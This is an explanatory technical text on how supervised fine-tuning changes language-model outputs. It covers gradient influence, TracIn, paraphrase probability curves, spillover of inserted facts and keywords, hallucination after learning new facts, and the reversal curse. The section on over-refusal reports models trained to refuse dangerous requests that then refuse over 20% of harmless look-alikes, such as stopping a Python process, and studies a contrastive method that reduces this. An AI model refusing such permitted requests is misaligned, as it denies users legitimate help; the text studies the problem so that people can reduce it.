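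After a small gradient step on one example, the log-probability of a second example's answer changes by approximately the learning rate times the inner product of the two examples' loss gradients. If the two examples are the same, the inner product is the gradient's squared length, so a small enough step makes that example's answer more likely. For two different examples the inner product can be negative, and training on one then makes the other's answer less likely.

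The inner product is also symmetric. With the same parameters and learning rate, a step on the France example changes the log-probability of a given answer about Germany by the same first-order amount as a step on that answer would change "Paris" for France. This holds only if each prompt keeps the same answer in both directions. The effect on "4" for an image of a 9 can differ in size from the effect on "9" for an image of a 4, because the images are paired with different answers in the two cases.

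*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) had already used this inner product in a method called TracIn. TracIn follows the loss on a test example through training and attributes each change to the training example used at that step. A training example's influence on the test example is the sum of the changes attributed to it, counted as positive if its steps lowered the test loss overall.

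In its ideal form, TracIn assumes plain gradient descent on one example at a time, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes as unrealistic in practice. Computing gradients at every step would also take a lot of compute. The practical version adds up the gradient inner products at a few saved checkpoints, each multiplied by the learning rate, as if the model visited every example once between checkpoints. Garima and colleagues reduced the computation further by using only selected layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents the checkpoint version, but warns that relying on selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

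*Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) extends the sum from single examples to whole datasets. It also repeats a warning from 2020 that a few outlying examples with very large gradients can receive too much credit. In SFT, a mistyped or mislabelled answer could be such an outlier, because an unlikely target produces a large residual. Dividing the inner product by the lengths of both gradients removes the effect of gradient size, but the result is a cosine, which no longer estimates the change in the loss.

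Influence functions, an older approach, estimate how the trained model would differ if an example had more or less weight in training. They multiply one of the gradients by the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Lin cites Grosse et al. (2023), who applied them to large language models. Lin notes that the inverse Hessian suppresses the directions that dominate the eNTK, so influence functions and TracIn may rank the same training examples differently.

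TracIn takes the training set as fixed and divides the changes that occurred during one run among the training examples. Its scores therefore don't show what would have happened without a particular example. If a dataset contains a hundred examples stating that Paris is the capital of France, the ones the model saw first may get most of the credit, because the residual was still large. Removing one of them might make almost no difference, since the model would still learn the answer from the other ninety-nine.

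## What happens to the trained answer, its paraphrases and other answers

Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned small open models and tracked the log-probabilities of 14 kinds of answer, only one of which was the training target. The trained answers became steadily more likely. Good paraphrases of them became slightly more likely at first, then less likely. Answers to other training questions kept becoming more likely on prompts they didn't fit.

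### The experiment

Ren and Sutherland drew 5,000 training examples from Anthropic-HH, a collection of dialogues with an assistant, and repeated the experiment with UltraFeedback, a collection of instructions and answers. Each example has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer, but SFT used only the prompt and the preferred answer. They trained Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.8 billion parameters.

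They chose 500 of the training prompts as probes and paired each with all 14 kinds of answer. Every 25 updates, or 100 examples at a batch size of 4, they measured the log-probability of each answer under teacher forcing and averaged the results over the 500 prompts.

One of the dialogues is about getting a cigarette smell out of a room. The preferred answer is "You mentioned something about a cigarette smell, can you tell me what happened?" ChatGPT wrote two paraphrases of each preferred and each rejected answer. It was told to keep the meaning and change the words in one, and to keep the format and change the meaning in the other. The model being tested also rewrote both answers and gave its own answer before fine-tuning.

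The other answers had nothing to do with the prompt. They included preferred answers to other questions from the training or test set, and random sentences written by ChatGPT, such as "The purple cat danced under the starry night sky with joyful abandon." The last two kinds of text were ungrammatical, made by shuffling the words of either the preferred answer or a random sentence.

| Answer, given a training prompt | Average log-probability during SFT |
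|---|---|
| Preferred answer (the training target) | Rises throughout |
| Preferred answer to another training question | Rises throughout, but more slowly |
| Rejected answer | Rises slightly, then falls |
| ChatGPT paraphrases of the preferred answer | Rise slightly, then fall |
| Preferred answer to a test-set question | Rises slightly, then falls |
| Random English sentence | Rises slightly, then falls, usually earlier |
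| Shuffled words | Falls from the start |

The trends were similar on both datasets and in the five models whose full curves Ren and Sutherland plotted. The early rises were small. In one Anthropic-HH run, the average for random sentences moved by about 4 over the first three epochs, and the average for test-set answers moved by about 10. The trained answers gained about 40 over a full run.

### Pull-up and push-down

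Ren and Sutherland explain these curves by two opposing effects on an untrained answer. Pull-up raises its probability because it is similar to a trained answer, while push-down lowers its probability because the trained answer gains probability.

Paraphrases, rejected answers and even random sentences somewhat resemble the trained answers, if only because they are all ordinary English. On this account, pull-up is stronger than push-down at first, so their probabilities all rise. As the model learns the trained answers, the residual shrinks and pull-up weakens until push-down is stronger and the probabilities fall. Shuffled words are too unlike the trained answers to get any noticeable pull-up, so their probabilities fall from the beginning.

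The timing of the peaks fits this explanation, since test-set answers generally peaked later than random sentences. Ren argues that push-down should affect both about equally, so the difference must come from pull-up. The test-set answers are mostly conversational replies like the trained ones, whereas the random sentences are mostly descriptions.

A smaller residual can't by itself turn a rise in an answer's probability into a fall. In the first-order formula, the residual multiplies the whole change, so halving its size halves both the upward and downward effects on that probability. For the rise to become a fall, either the residual's direction or the way the model's current prediction converts logit changes into probability changes must also change.

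The earlier three-token example shows how this can happen. "Paris" is the target, "Lyon" has a similar output vector, and "The" starts with a probability of 0.8. Suppose gradient descent changes only the context vector, with a learning rate of 1.

| Steps | Paris | Lyon | The |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
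| 5 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

"Lyon" first gains probability because the training steps move probability away from "The" and towards city names. Once "The" has lost most of its probability, "Lyon" is the main competitor of "Paris", and further training lowers its probability, even though the kernel is the same at every step. A word in a paraphrase could follow the same path, gaining while the model learns the general kind of answer and losing while it learns the exact wording.

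Fine-tuning also has to lower the probabilities of other answers through individual tokens. Even after training, an answer with the average log-probability was so unlikely as a whole that its gain barely reduced the total probability of all other answers. At a single position, however, the target token can easily take a large share of the probability from competing tokens.

Ren and Sutherland's lower bound on the kernel showed that trained answers had a large influence on shuffled text, especially late in fine-tuning, and that the influence was negative. If the kernel between trained answers and shuffled words were close to zero, the formula would predict almost no change after the first word, rather than a steady fall in probability. Training on ordinary sentences probably makes the model more confident in ordinary continuations across many contexts, which lowers the probability of words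 that break the grammar.

The curves also combine the effects of many training steps. Each probe prompt appeared only once per epoch, so most of the steps that shaped a curve were on other prompts. A paraphrase's probability might rise at first simply because the model was learning the general style of the dataset.

### Prompts that were not in the training set

To separate these effects, Ren and Sutherland built a second set of probes from test-set prompts. Neither the prompts nor their answers appeared in training. They compared the curves for these held-out prompts with the curves for training prompts, using Anthropic-HH and models from both families.

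The difference between the two sets was largest for the preferred answer, followed by preferred answers to other questions, paraphrases that kept the meaning, and paraphrases that kept the format. In the held-out set, the answers to other questions were also new to the model, so the difference for those answers shows the effect of having trained on them.

The difference for paraphrases suggests that training on an answer makes its paraphrases more likely, beyond the effect of any general change in style. But Ren and Sutherland compared the curves by eye and describe the ordering as rough, so the result is weak evidence of how large the effect is.

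### Wording, format and meaning

After the first updates, the trained answer was much more likely than before, but its paraphrases were losing probability. Unrelated answers from the training set were still becoming more likely as responses to the same prompt. Training on an answer's exact words, even with a different prompt, raised its probability more than training on a paraphrase did.

Ren and Sutherland used the model's own answer from before fine-tuning as a baseline, since the drop in its probability shows how far the model has moved from its starting point. Paraphrases of the preferred answer still got some benefit from fine-tuning, because their probability fell more slowly than the baseline. The probability of paraphrases of the rejected answer fell at about the same rate as the baseline.

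They then trained Pythia-1.4B on the rejected Anthropic-HH answers instead. The probability of the rejected answer's paraphrases fell slightly more slowly than the baseline, while that of the preferred answer's paraphrases matched it. This is good evidence for pull-up, because the advantage moved with the training target. If the preferred paraphrases had simply been easier for the model to write, they should have kept their advantage when the target changed.

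The evidence on format is weaker. Paraphrases that kept the format usually had higher probabilities than those that kept the meaning, and Ren and Sutherland take this as a sign that SFT may depend more on format than on meaning. But a paraphrase may have a higher probability because its wording is shorter or more common, so the relevant measure is how much its probability changed from before training. ChatGPT, which wrote the paraphrases, also didn't always change the meaning when instructed to. In the cigarette example, both the rejected answer and its format-keeping paraphrase offer more help if the user describes the situation.

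Ren and Sutherland also trained models on other kinds of answer and measured how each affected the probabilities of the rest. Training on a ChatGPT paraphrase raised the probability of other ChatGPT-written text more than that of the original answer, whether the original was a preferred or a rejected answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that a language model tends to use certain phrases, which act as a kind of "fingerprint".

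If this is right, fine-tuning on a dataset written by one chatbot could make a model more likely to write in that chatbot's style, even on topics well beyond those in the dataset. But the experiment didn't include answers from a second chatbot, so the shared feature could be polished, machine-written English in general rather than anything specific to ChatGPT.

### Answers to the wrong question

The preferred answers to other training questions kept gaining probability even though the model never saw them with the probe prompt. Ren and Sutherland's explanation is that training on the probe prompt with its own answer raises the probability of these other answers, and training on each of them with its original prompt probably raises it more. Together, these two effects outweigh push-down.

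The test-set answers serve as a control because they come from the same kind of data and fit the probe prompts just as badly, but the model never trained on them. Their probabilities rose and then fell, so learning the dataset's style can't fully explain why the probabilities of the training answers kept rising.

From this, Ren and Sutherland propose what they call a hypothetical explanation for one kind of hallucination, in which a model presents something false as fact. A fine-tuned model might answer one question with facts or phrases it learned from the answer to another.

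The measurements don't show how often the model produces a mismatched answer, because such an answer can gain log-probability and still be too rare to appear in a sample. They also don't show where in the answer the gain occurred. Suppose an answer has 50 tokens and the probability of each of the last 45 doubles. Its log-probability rises by about 31, but the model is no more likely to begin the answer. Teacher forcing supplies the opening words, and the model may only have memorised what follows them.

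Borrowing could become common if the gain is in the first few words, but if it is in the later words, borrowing would happen mainly after the model had begun a wrong answer by chance. Separate curves for each word position would distinguish these cases. Counting borrowed phrases in sampled answers before and after SFT would then show how often users would see them.

In his later thesis, Ren limits the explanation to a type of hallucination in which a model uses something from its training data out of context. His example, from Ravichander et al. (2025), is a model that imports a function called "fscore" from the scikit-learn programming library. The function doesn't exist, but the name may have appeared in online discussions of the F1 score. The example illustrates this kind of mistake, but it isn't evidence about SFT, because the proposed source of the name is pretraining data.

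Ren also expects borrowing to be stronger between similar prompts and suggests that more detailed prompts might reduce it. The original experiment didn't test this because it averaged over answers from other questions without grouping them by prompt similarity.

### Tests of hallucination after fine-tuning

No one seems to have directly replicated the answer curves on larger models. In September 2025, Ren still described the experimental support for his account of fine-tuning as limited to medium-sized datasets and models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Computing the kernel is computationally intensive. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which uses the same decomposition to study unnecessary refusals, considers only the first token and uses an approximation to avoid running out of GPU memory. But measuring the answer curves takes only ordinary forward passes, so researchers could repeat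 that experiment on much larger models.

The closest test on larger models, in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), measures whether answers are correct. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). They followed the design of *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), which Ren and Sutherland cite as an earlier observation of the problem. They trained each model on 8,000 factual questions that it already answered reliably and 8,000 that it never answered correctly. They then tested it on other questions that it had answered reliably before fine-tuning.

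The 1.5-billion-parameter model first reached 93% test accuracy as it learned the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. A model trained only on facts it already knew ended at about 96%. The larger models showed the same qualitative trends. So learning new facts, rather than fine-tuning itself, caused most of the errors.

Kaplan and colleagues then tested whether learning new facts lowers accuracy on known facts more when the prompts for both are similar. They taught models invented facts about which country a place is in, giving some places names made from pieces of real city names, such as "Bergadena", and others random identifiers. With a million new facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 points, compared with at most 4 for the identifiers.

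Replacing parts of the realistic names with random characters gave two intermediate cases. The table shows how similar each kind of name was to real cities in the model's last layer before fine-tuning, and how much accuracy the model lost after training on 10,000 facts.

| Kind of name | Average cosine similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
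| Realistic, two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Realistic, one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a formula like the earlier one for the lower layers, but they replace H with a single number for the overlap between the two subjects. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the logit of "Greece" for Milan in proportion to that overlap. If this logit exceeds the logit of "Italy", the model gives the wrong country for Milan.

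This supports the idea that answers can move between similar prompts, and gives reason to doubt that they often do so between unrelated ones. It doesn't contradict the rising curves, because a wrong answer can become more likely without becoming the model's output. But accuracy doesn't distinguish one wrong answer from another, so to confirm borrowing, a test would have to check whether the wrong countries the model gave were the ones in the new facts about similar names.

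Other explanations are that models learn to guess. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) argues that training on facts a model doesn't know rewards plausible answers and discourages it from admitting uncertainty. Kaplan and colleagues think their results are hard to explain by guessing alone, since the identifiers were just as unfamiliar as the realistic names but did little damage. However, they studied questions that the model used to answer correctly, so a learned habit of guessing could still explain errors on questions whose answers it never knew.

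*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) proposes that borrowing can happen even when prompts aren't similar. When a model can't work out the answer to an unfamiliar training prompt, it can still reduce its loss by learning which answers are common for such prompts. On exam and trivia questions, the outputs of fine-tuned models moved towards the distribution of those common answers as the questions became less familiar. Unlike Ren and Sutherland's curves, these results are for new questions, but they show borrowing of a general pattern of answers rather than of one particular answer.

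Tracing errors to individual training examples would help to separate these explanations. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) describes a suitable setting, in which models were trained on biographies of invented people. When asked about people who weren't in the training data, the models gave wrong details, but less confidently than they gave details they had learned. The paper does not establish which training biographies influenced those answers, or what made the models treat the unfamiliar people as similar to the people in those biographies.

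## How learned facts and refusals spread to other prompts

Researchers can add one unusual text to an ordinary training run to trace how that text changes a model's answers. Researchers at Google DeepMind did this with more than a thousand texts and found that a model trained on a text with an unexpected word could start using that word in answers to unrelated questions of the same kind. Refusals also spread from dangerous requests to harmless ones that look like them. But a model that learns "A is B" often can't state that "B is A", even though the two statements are logically equivalent.

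### Fabricated facts

Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, wrote five short paragraphs that contradict common knowledge. In one, mammals come from Uranus and reached Earth 79 million years ago on a space toilet. They prepared about 200 phrasings of each paragraph and mixed them into the fine-tuning data for PaLM-8B, a Google language model, testing one fabricated fact at a time.

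After this training, the model also gave "79" as the running speed of mammals, the distance they travelled and a figure about their DNA. Each fabricated paragraph had two control versions that contained the same unusual words, one in sensible sentences and the other with the word order jumbled. Both controls caused significantly less spillover, so repeated exposure to the words didn't fully explain it. The model also forgot the controls sooner than the fabricated paragraphs, and it could still predict some of the key words in a fabricated paragraph 10,000 steps after last seeing it.

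### Single surprising texts

Five facts were too few to show which property of a text causes spillover. In a larger study, *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) used 1,320 texts, 110 for each of 12 keywords. The keywords were colours, places, jobs and foods, such as "vermilion", "Tajikistan", "electrician" and "haggis". The texts for each keyword ranged from true statements through odd stories and falsehoods to randomly ordered words.

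In each run, one text replaced one of the eight examples in a batch, for 20 batches in a row during instruction fine-tuning or up to 40 during further pretraining on Wikipedia. Every text had its own run. The researchers then measured the keyword's probability after short prompts on the same theme, such as "The color of sand typically is". They call this kind of spillover "priming" and score it as

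S = average over test prompts of P_after(keyword | prompt) / P_before(keyword | prompt)

Suppose the probability of "vermilion" rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 on one prompt and from 0.001 to 0.002 on another. The ratios are 100 and 2, and the score is their average, 51. One prompt with a large relative increase can dominate the average, and a high score doesn't necessarily mean the model often writes the word. Sun and colleagues therefore also sampled text from the model and confirmed that the keyword appeared more often.

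One training text about hurricanes ends by saying that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model described polluted water as "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion", and also used the word for sand and human skin. The effect was much weaker on prompts about other themes, such as countries or jobs.

The researchers compared eight measurements they could make before training, including the text's length, its readability and the model's loss on it. The best predictor of spillover was the probability that the model gave the keyword at its place in the text. Training on the text caused spillover when this probability was below about one in a thousand, and very little when it was higher. The pattern held for PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama models and for both kinds of training. It appeared after as few as three presentations of a text, spaced 20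 batches apart. The relationship was much weaker when the researchers put the text in the prompt instead of training on it.

All 110 texts for a keyword share the same test prompts, so the keyword's starting probability on those prompts can't explain why some texts caused more spillover than others. The size of the first training step can't explain much either, because the push on the keyword's logit is almost as strong when its probability is 0.1 as when it is 0.00001.

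Over many steps, the total increase in log-probability depends on how probable the text was at the start. Training has to raise the log-probability by about 2.3 to bring a probability of 0.1 close to 1, and by about 11.5 if the probability starts at 0.00001. If a fixed share of this increase carried over to other prompts about colour, the less probable text would cause more spillover. Sun and colleagues tested a similar idea by comparing the gain on the trained text with the spillover during the first five steps. The two rose together in PaLM-2 but not in Llama or Gemma, and the researchers say they do not yet understand the mechanism.

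### Two ways to reduce keyword spillover

The first remedy is to rewrite the text so that the keyword is less surprising. One text claimed that a ripe banana is vermilion. The rewritten version first describes the banana as "a bright red-orange color" and then gives "vermilion" as the more accurate name. Sun and colleagues call the added words stepping stones. They tested the method on the texts that had caused the most spillover for each keyword.

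The second remedy cancels part of the training and leaves the text unchanged. After 20 steps, the researchers took the parameters with the largest 8% of updates and reset them to their earlier values. They discovered this remedy by accident while testing which updates were necessary to keep.

| Model | Reduction in spillover score from stepping stones | Reduction from cancelling the largest 8% of updates |
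|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2 | 75% | 96% |
| Gemma-2B | about 50% | about 70% |
| Llama-7B | about 50% | about 50% |

The models still learned the original text under both methods, and cancelling updates didn't worsen PaLM-2's predictions on Wikipedia.

The stepping-stone result suggests that a keyword's low probability helps cause spillover, since simple rewrites and added consequences of the claim reduced spillover less than stepping stones did. But the result doesn't isolate probability as the cause, because the extra words also change the context in which the model learns the keyword. A context ending in "a bright red-orange color, more accurately described as" may have less in common with "The color of sand typically is", which would make the kernel between them smaller.

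Sun and colleagues don't know why cancelling the largest updates works. One possible reason is that the keyword can lose part of its gain on the trained text and still be very likely there. Suppose the keyword's logit leads its only serious competitor by 8 on the trained text, and training has raised its log-probability by 4 on another prompt. If cancelling the updates halves both numbers, the keyword's probability on the trained text falls only from 0.9997 to 0.98. On the other prompt, the ratio in the spillover score falls from e⁴, about 55, to e², about 7.

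The right share to cancel probably depends on the run. In the 2024 experiments, removing the largest 20% of a fabricated fact's updates erased the fact completely. In the same study, Sun and colleagues also tried to stop the model from learning the false fact at all. Every 500 steps, they kept only the largest 15% of the combined updates from the fact and the ordinary training data. The model learned the ordinary task almost as well as before but hardly learned the fact.

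### What new facts do to old ones

The experiments by Kaplan and colleagues showed that learning new facts can also make a model lose some of its old ones. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues had already found this effect in PaLM 2-S, a small version of PaLM 2. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer under ten different prompts, even with repeated sampling. They then varied the share of unknown facts in a training set of fixed size.

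In one experiment, a model was trained only on facts it didn't already know. When training stopped at the best point, usually after 5 to 10 epochs, the model still correctly answered 95.6% of the test questions whose answers it had known best before training. After 50 epochs, it had learned all the new facts but correctly answered only 55.8% of those test questions.

Across all the mixtures, a simple equation fitted the test accuracy well (R² = 0.86):

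accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned)

Both quantities in brackets are shares of the whole training set. On questions about kinds of fact that weren't in the training data, the same equation had coefficients of +3.2 and −3.0. Learning the location of one place could therefore lower accuracy on questions about who founded a company, but by much less than on other questions like those in training.

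The model learned unknown facts more slowly than known ones. An unlikely answer's log-probability has to rise further before it becomes the model's first choice, even though unlikely targets produce larger residuals. Known facts may also help one another, since each one trains the model to use the required format for facts it has already learned.

Most of the damage came late in training, so stopping early avoided much of it. Replacing the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know" also reduced the damage. When half the training facts were unknown, accuracy in the ordinary run fell from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8% after 50 epochs. With the replaced answers, accuracy stayed at 61.8%, but this counts only the questions the model answered, which fell from 58.7% of the total to 55.6% between the same two points.

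In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a similar experiment on five Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They sorted training facts into five groups by how often the pretrained model completed them correctly. Each run used facts from one group and showed the model each example once. They report that accuracy peaked at 240 examples, or 30 steps at their batch size of 8, and that more data often lowered it.

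The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B. The last column shows the accuracy after they restored the pretrained values of the 20% of parameters that had changed most.

| How often the model already knew the training facts | Accuracy with 240 examples | Accuracy with 1,920 examples | 1,920 examples, after the reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 55.3% | 45.0% | 54.8% |
| Up to 25% of the time | 58.0% | 52.4% | 58.3% |
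| 25–50% | 59.3% | 58.8% | 62.2% |
| 50–75% | 59.1% | 57.7% | 58.9% |
| More than 75% | 54.0% | 55.2% | 58.7% |

The extra examples substantially reduced accuracy only when the model knew few or none of the facts, and accuracy rose slightly in the best-known group. Ye and colleagues highlight a drop of up to 14%, but this compares 1,920 unknown facts with 240 partly known ones, so it reflects both a larger dataset and less familiar facts.

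All the training facts were about locations. For the models trained on unknown facts, increasing the number of training examples from 240 to 1,920 lowered scores by about 3 percentage points on questions about other topics, compared with 10 on location questions. This agrees with the earlier PaLM 2 result that the damage extends to other kinds of question but is weaker there.

Resetting the most-changed parameters recovered most of the lost accuracy, much as cancelling the largest updates reduced keyword spillover. But resetting 40% of the parameters lowered accuracy in the second group from 52.4% to 22.1%.

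Both experiments used short factual questions that the model had to answer from memory. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) notes that earlier work had mostly used this format and mixed different types of knowledge in training. The effect could therefore be larger or smaller in longer answers or other tasks.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Developers often fine-tune models to refuse dangerous requests. The models then also refuse some harmless ones, such as "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program. Researchers call this over-refusal.

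*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the one-step formula to explain how refusals spread. The researchers fine-tuned three open models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. As training continued, the models refused more of the harmful requests, but also more of the harmless requests that looked like them. By the end, they refused more than 20% of these look-alikes.

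The researchers analyzed only the first token of the answer, because a model that starts with "I'm sorry" will usually go on to refuse. If the kernel links two prompts, training the model to start a refusal on one also makes that first token more likely on the other. The researchers measured this link by dividing the kernel's norm for the two prompts by its norm for a prompt paired with itself. The resulting ratio was high on average between harmful requests and their look-alikes, and it stayed fairly stable during fine-tuning. Ordinary SFT therefore did little to make the model treat the two kinds of prompt differently.

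The norm measures the strength of this link but not its direction. It was also higher between look-alikes and general prompts than between two general prompts.

The researchers then tried to weaken the link before teaching the model to refuse. They trained the lower layers to give harmful requests and look-alikes different internal vectors, using a contrastive loss, which pulls vectors from the same group together and pushes those from different groups apart. Afterward, they ran the same refusal training as before.

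The table compares models with and without the extra stage. Compliance is the share of 1,319 harmless prompts that look harmful, from the OR-Bench benchmark, that received a real answer. Safety is the average share of safe responses across five sets of harmful requests.

| Model | Compliance | Safety | Answers preferred to those of the model without the extra stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% → 83% | 72% → 81% | 51.8% |
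| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% → 71% | 95% → 94% | 45.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59% → 85% | 93% → 91% | 46.0% |

The extra stage made all three models more likely to answer harmless requests, with little or no loss of safety. However, a judge model chose the original answers slightly more often for the two larger models, and Llama-3-8B's score on a science question benchmark fell from 56% to 51%.

Adding look-alikes to the ordinary fine-tuning data helped less: compliance on OR-Bench reached 53% for Qwen2.5-7B and stayed at 59% for Llama-3-8B. Weakening the link between the two kinds of prompt reduced over-refusal more than adding look-alikes alone did, which supports the idea that the link causes over-refusal.

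The direct evidence that the kernel shrank is more limited. The researchers measured it on 25 prompts of each kind, and the look-alikes came from XSTest, a benchmark whose harmless prompts they had also used in the contrastive stage. The better compliance on OR-Bench suggests the separation extended to new prompts, but the kernel measurements don't test this.

### Facts that don't spread to the reverse question

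A model fine-tuned on the invented fact that Alice's husband is Bob may learn to answer "Who is Alice's husband?" but still fail on "Who is Bob's wife?" Berglund and colleagues identified this failure, known as the reversal curse, in 2023.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that training on the sentence about Alice raises the probability of "Bob" in a context that contains "Alice", but the loss does not train the model to predict "Alice" in a context that contains "Bob".

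Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, analysed this in a model simple enough to solve. Each token has a fixed vector, and the logit of token y after token x is

z(y | x) = xᵀ Θ y

where Θ is a matrix of trainable weights. If the vectors are one-hot, each pair of tokens has its own weight. Training on "Alice, Bob" changes the weights in Alice's row and leaves the weight from Bob to Alice exactly as it was.

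Real token vectors overlap, so some of the change can carry over. Write a for Alice's vector, b for Bob's and v̄ for the average token vector, weighted by the model's predictions after "Alice". One gradient step on "Alice, Bob" changes the two logits by

Δz(Bob | Alice) = η (a · a) (b · (b − v̄))

Δz(Alice | Bob) = η (b · a) (a · (b − v̄))

Zhu and colleagues assume random vectors with a length of about 1. In 1,000 dimensions, the inner product of two such vectors is typically about 0.03. If v̄ is small, the forward change is about η, while the reverse change is about η × 0.03², roughly a thousandth as large. The reverse change is smaller because it is multiplied by two inner products, one between the contexts and one between the answers.

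With enough dimensions, the loss on the reverse question provably stays high even when the training loss becomes very small. This holds even if the training data contains many other pairs in both directions. In principle, a model could learn from these pairs that the relation is reversible, but this model doesn't learn that rule through gradient descent. Experiments with multi-layer transformers showed the same asymmetry.

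### Ways around the reversal curse

The most direct solution is to include the reverse statement in the training data. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* that adding sentences with no information about the marriage, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", can also help. With these sentences added, a model with about 1 billion parameters answered up to 50% of the reverse questions correctly, compared with almost none after training only on the forward facts.

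Their explanation concerns a whole training run rather than one step. They study a one-layer transformer in which the product of two trained matrices links input names to output names. After long training, gradient descent on such a product tends towards solutions with a small nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values). A small nuclear norm favours simple patterns that rows and columns can share.

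In a simplified example with one couple, training fixes three of the links at 1 and leaves the link from Bob to Alice free.

| | Input: Alice | Input: Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Output: Alice | 1 (identity sentence) | free |
| Output: Bob | 1 (forward fact) | 1 (identity sentence) |

The nuclear norm is about 2.24 if the free link is 0 and exactly 2 if it is 1, so the solution with the smaller norm includes the reverse fact. Without the identity sentences, training fixes only the link from Alice to Bob, and the solution with the smallest norm leaves all the other links at 0. In the full model, the word for the relation also contributes to the logits and helps determine whether the model outputs Alice or Bob.

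The proof assumes that the vectors for "husband" and "wife" point in exactly opposite directions and that attention is fixed. The 50% result suggests that something similar can happen in a pretrained model, though the model still failed half of the reverse questions.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied another approach, training a model to fill in hidden words anywhere in a sentence. On four reversal benchmarks, this worked only when training made the model predict the entity that the fact starts from, such as "Alice". The identity sentences also make the model predict that entity. Even the models that succeeded seemed to store the two directions as separate entries rather than as one fact.

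In 2026, researchers could reduce the reversal curse by changing the data or the training objective, but ordinary training on forward facts still produced it. The identity-sentence result comes from a small model, so it doesn't show how often the largest current models fail on reverse questions.

### What kind of similarity matters

The kernel compares positions in a text, regardless of whether one statement implies another. The hurricane text and the question about sand have little meaning in common, but both reach a point where the next word should be a colour. Training that makes a word more likely at the first point could therefore make it more likely at the second too. Refusals spread easily for a similar reason, because the same opening words can begin a refusal of almost any request.

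The reverse fact has a different context and a different answer. Even if the model treated the two questions about Alice and Bob as very similar, training would most directly raise the probability of "Bob" as the answer to both, including the question that asks who Bob's wife is.

A learned fact or refusal can spread to prompts with related meanings when pretraining has given those prompts similar internal vectors, as it had for the realistic place names that Kaplan and colleagues tested. Prompts can also have similar vectors because they share a format, a tone or an expected type of answer.

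This account explains the spread of particular words better than it explains some losses of accuracy. Learning many new facts about locations lowered accuracy on old facts about company founders, even though the two kinds of fact rarely have an answer in common. A habit of guessing or a general drift away from the pretrained model could explain that result without any shared keyword. Shared words alone also don't easily explain broad misalignment after narrow training.

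To find unwanted spillover, a developer should test the model on paraphrases of the training data, its logical consequences, and unrelated questions that call for the same type of answer. The unrelated questions are especially important if the training answer contains a word that had a very low probability before fine-tuning.

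## Where the probability goes over a whole training run

If a dataset contains several answers to the same prompt, SFT moves the model towards giving each answer a probability equal to its share of the data. But many datasets contain only one answer per prompt, and repeated training on that answer pushes its probability towards 1, even when other answers are just as good.

### The distribution that minimises the loss

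Suppose a dataset contains the question about the capital of France 100 times, with the answer "Paris." 70 times and "The capital of France is Paris." 30 times. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat each answer as a single token and suppose that no other answers exist. Write q(v) for an answer's share of the data and p(v) for the model's probability. The average loss is

−Σ q(v) log p(v) = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

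H(q) is the entropy of the data, −Σ q(v) log q(v), which training can't change. KL(q‖p) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ q(v) log(q(v)/p(v)), which is zero when p and q are the same and positive otherwise. The average loss is therefore lowest, at 0.61, when the model gives the two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. A model that gave "Paris." a probability of 0.9 would have an average loss of 0.76.

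The residuals balance at the same point. When "Paris." has a probability of 0.7, each of its 70 examples pushes its logit up by 0.3 and each of the other 30 pushes it down by 0.7, so the upward and downward pushes both total 21.

In a real answer, this applies at every token position. The loss is lowest when the model's next-token distribution matches how often each token follows that context in the data, so cross-entropy does not by itself push the model towards certainty.

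### One answer per prompt

Without the 30 longer answers, the loss is just −log p("Paris."). It keeps falling as the probability approaches 1, so no finite logits minimize it. The table shows how the probabilities change in the free-logit model, starting from 0.7 and 0.3 with a step size of 0.1.

| Steps (approximate) | "Paris." | The longer answer | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
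| 40 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
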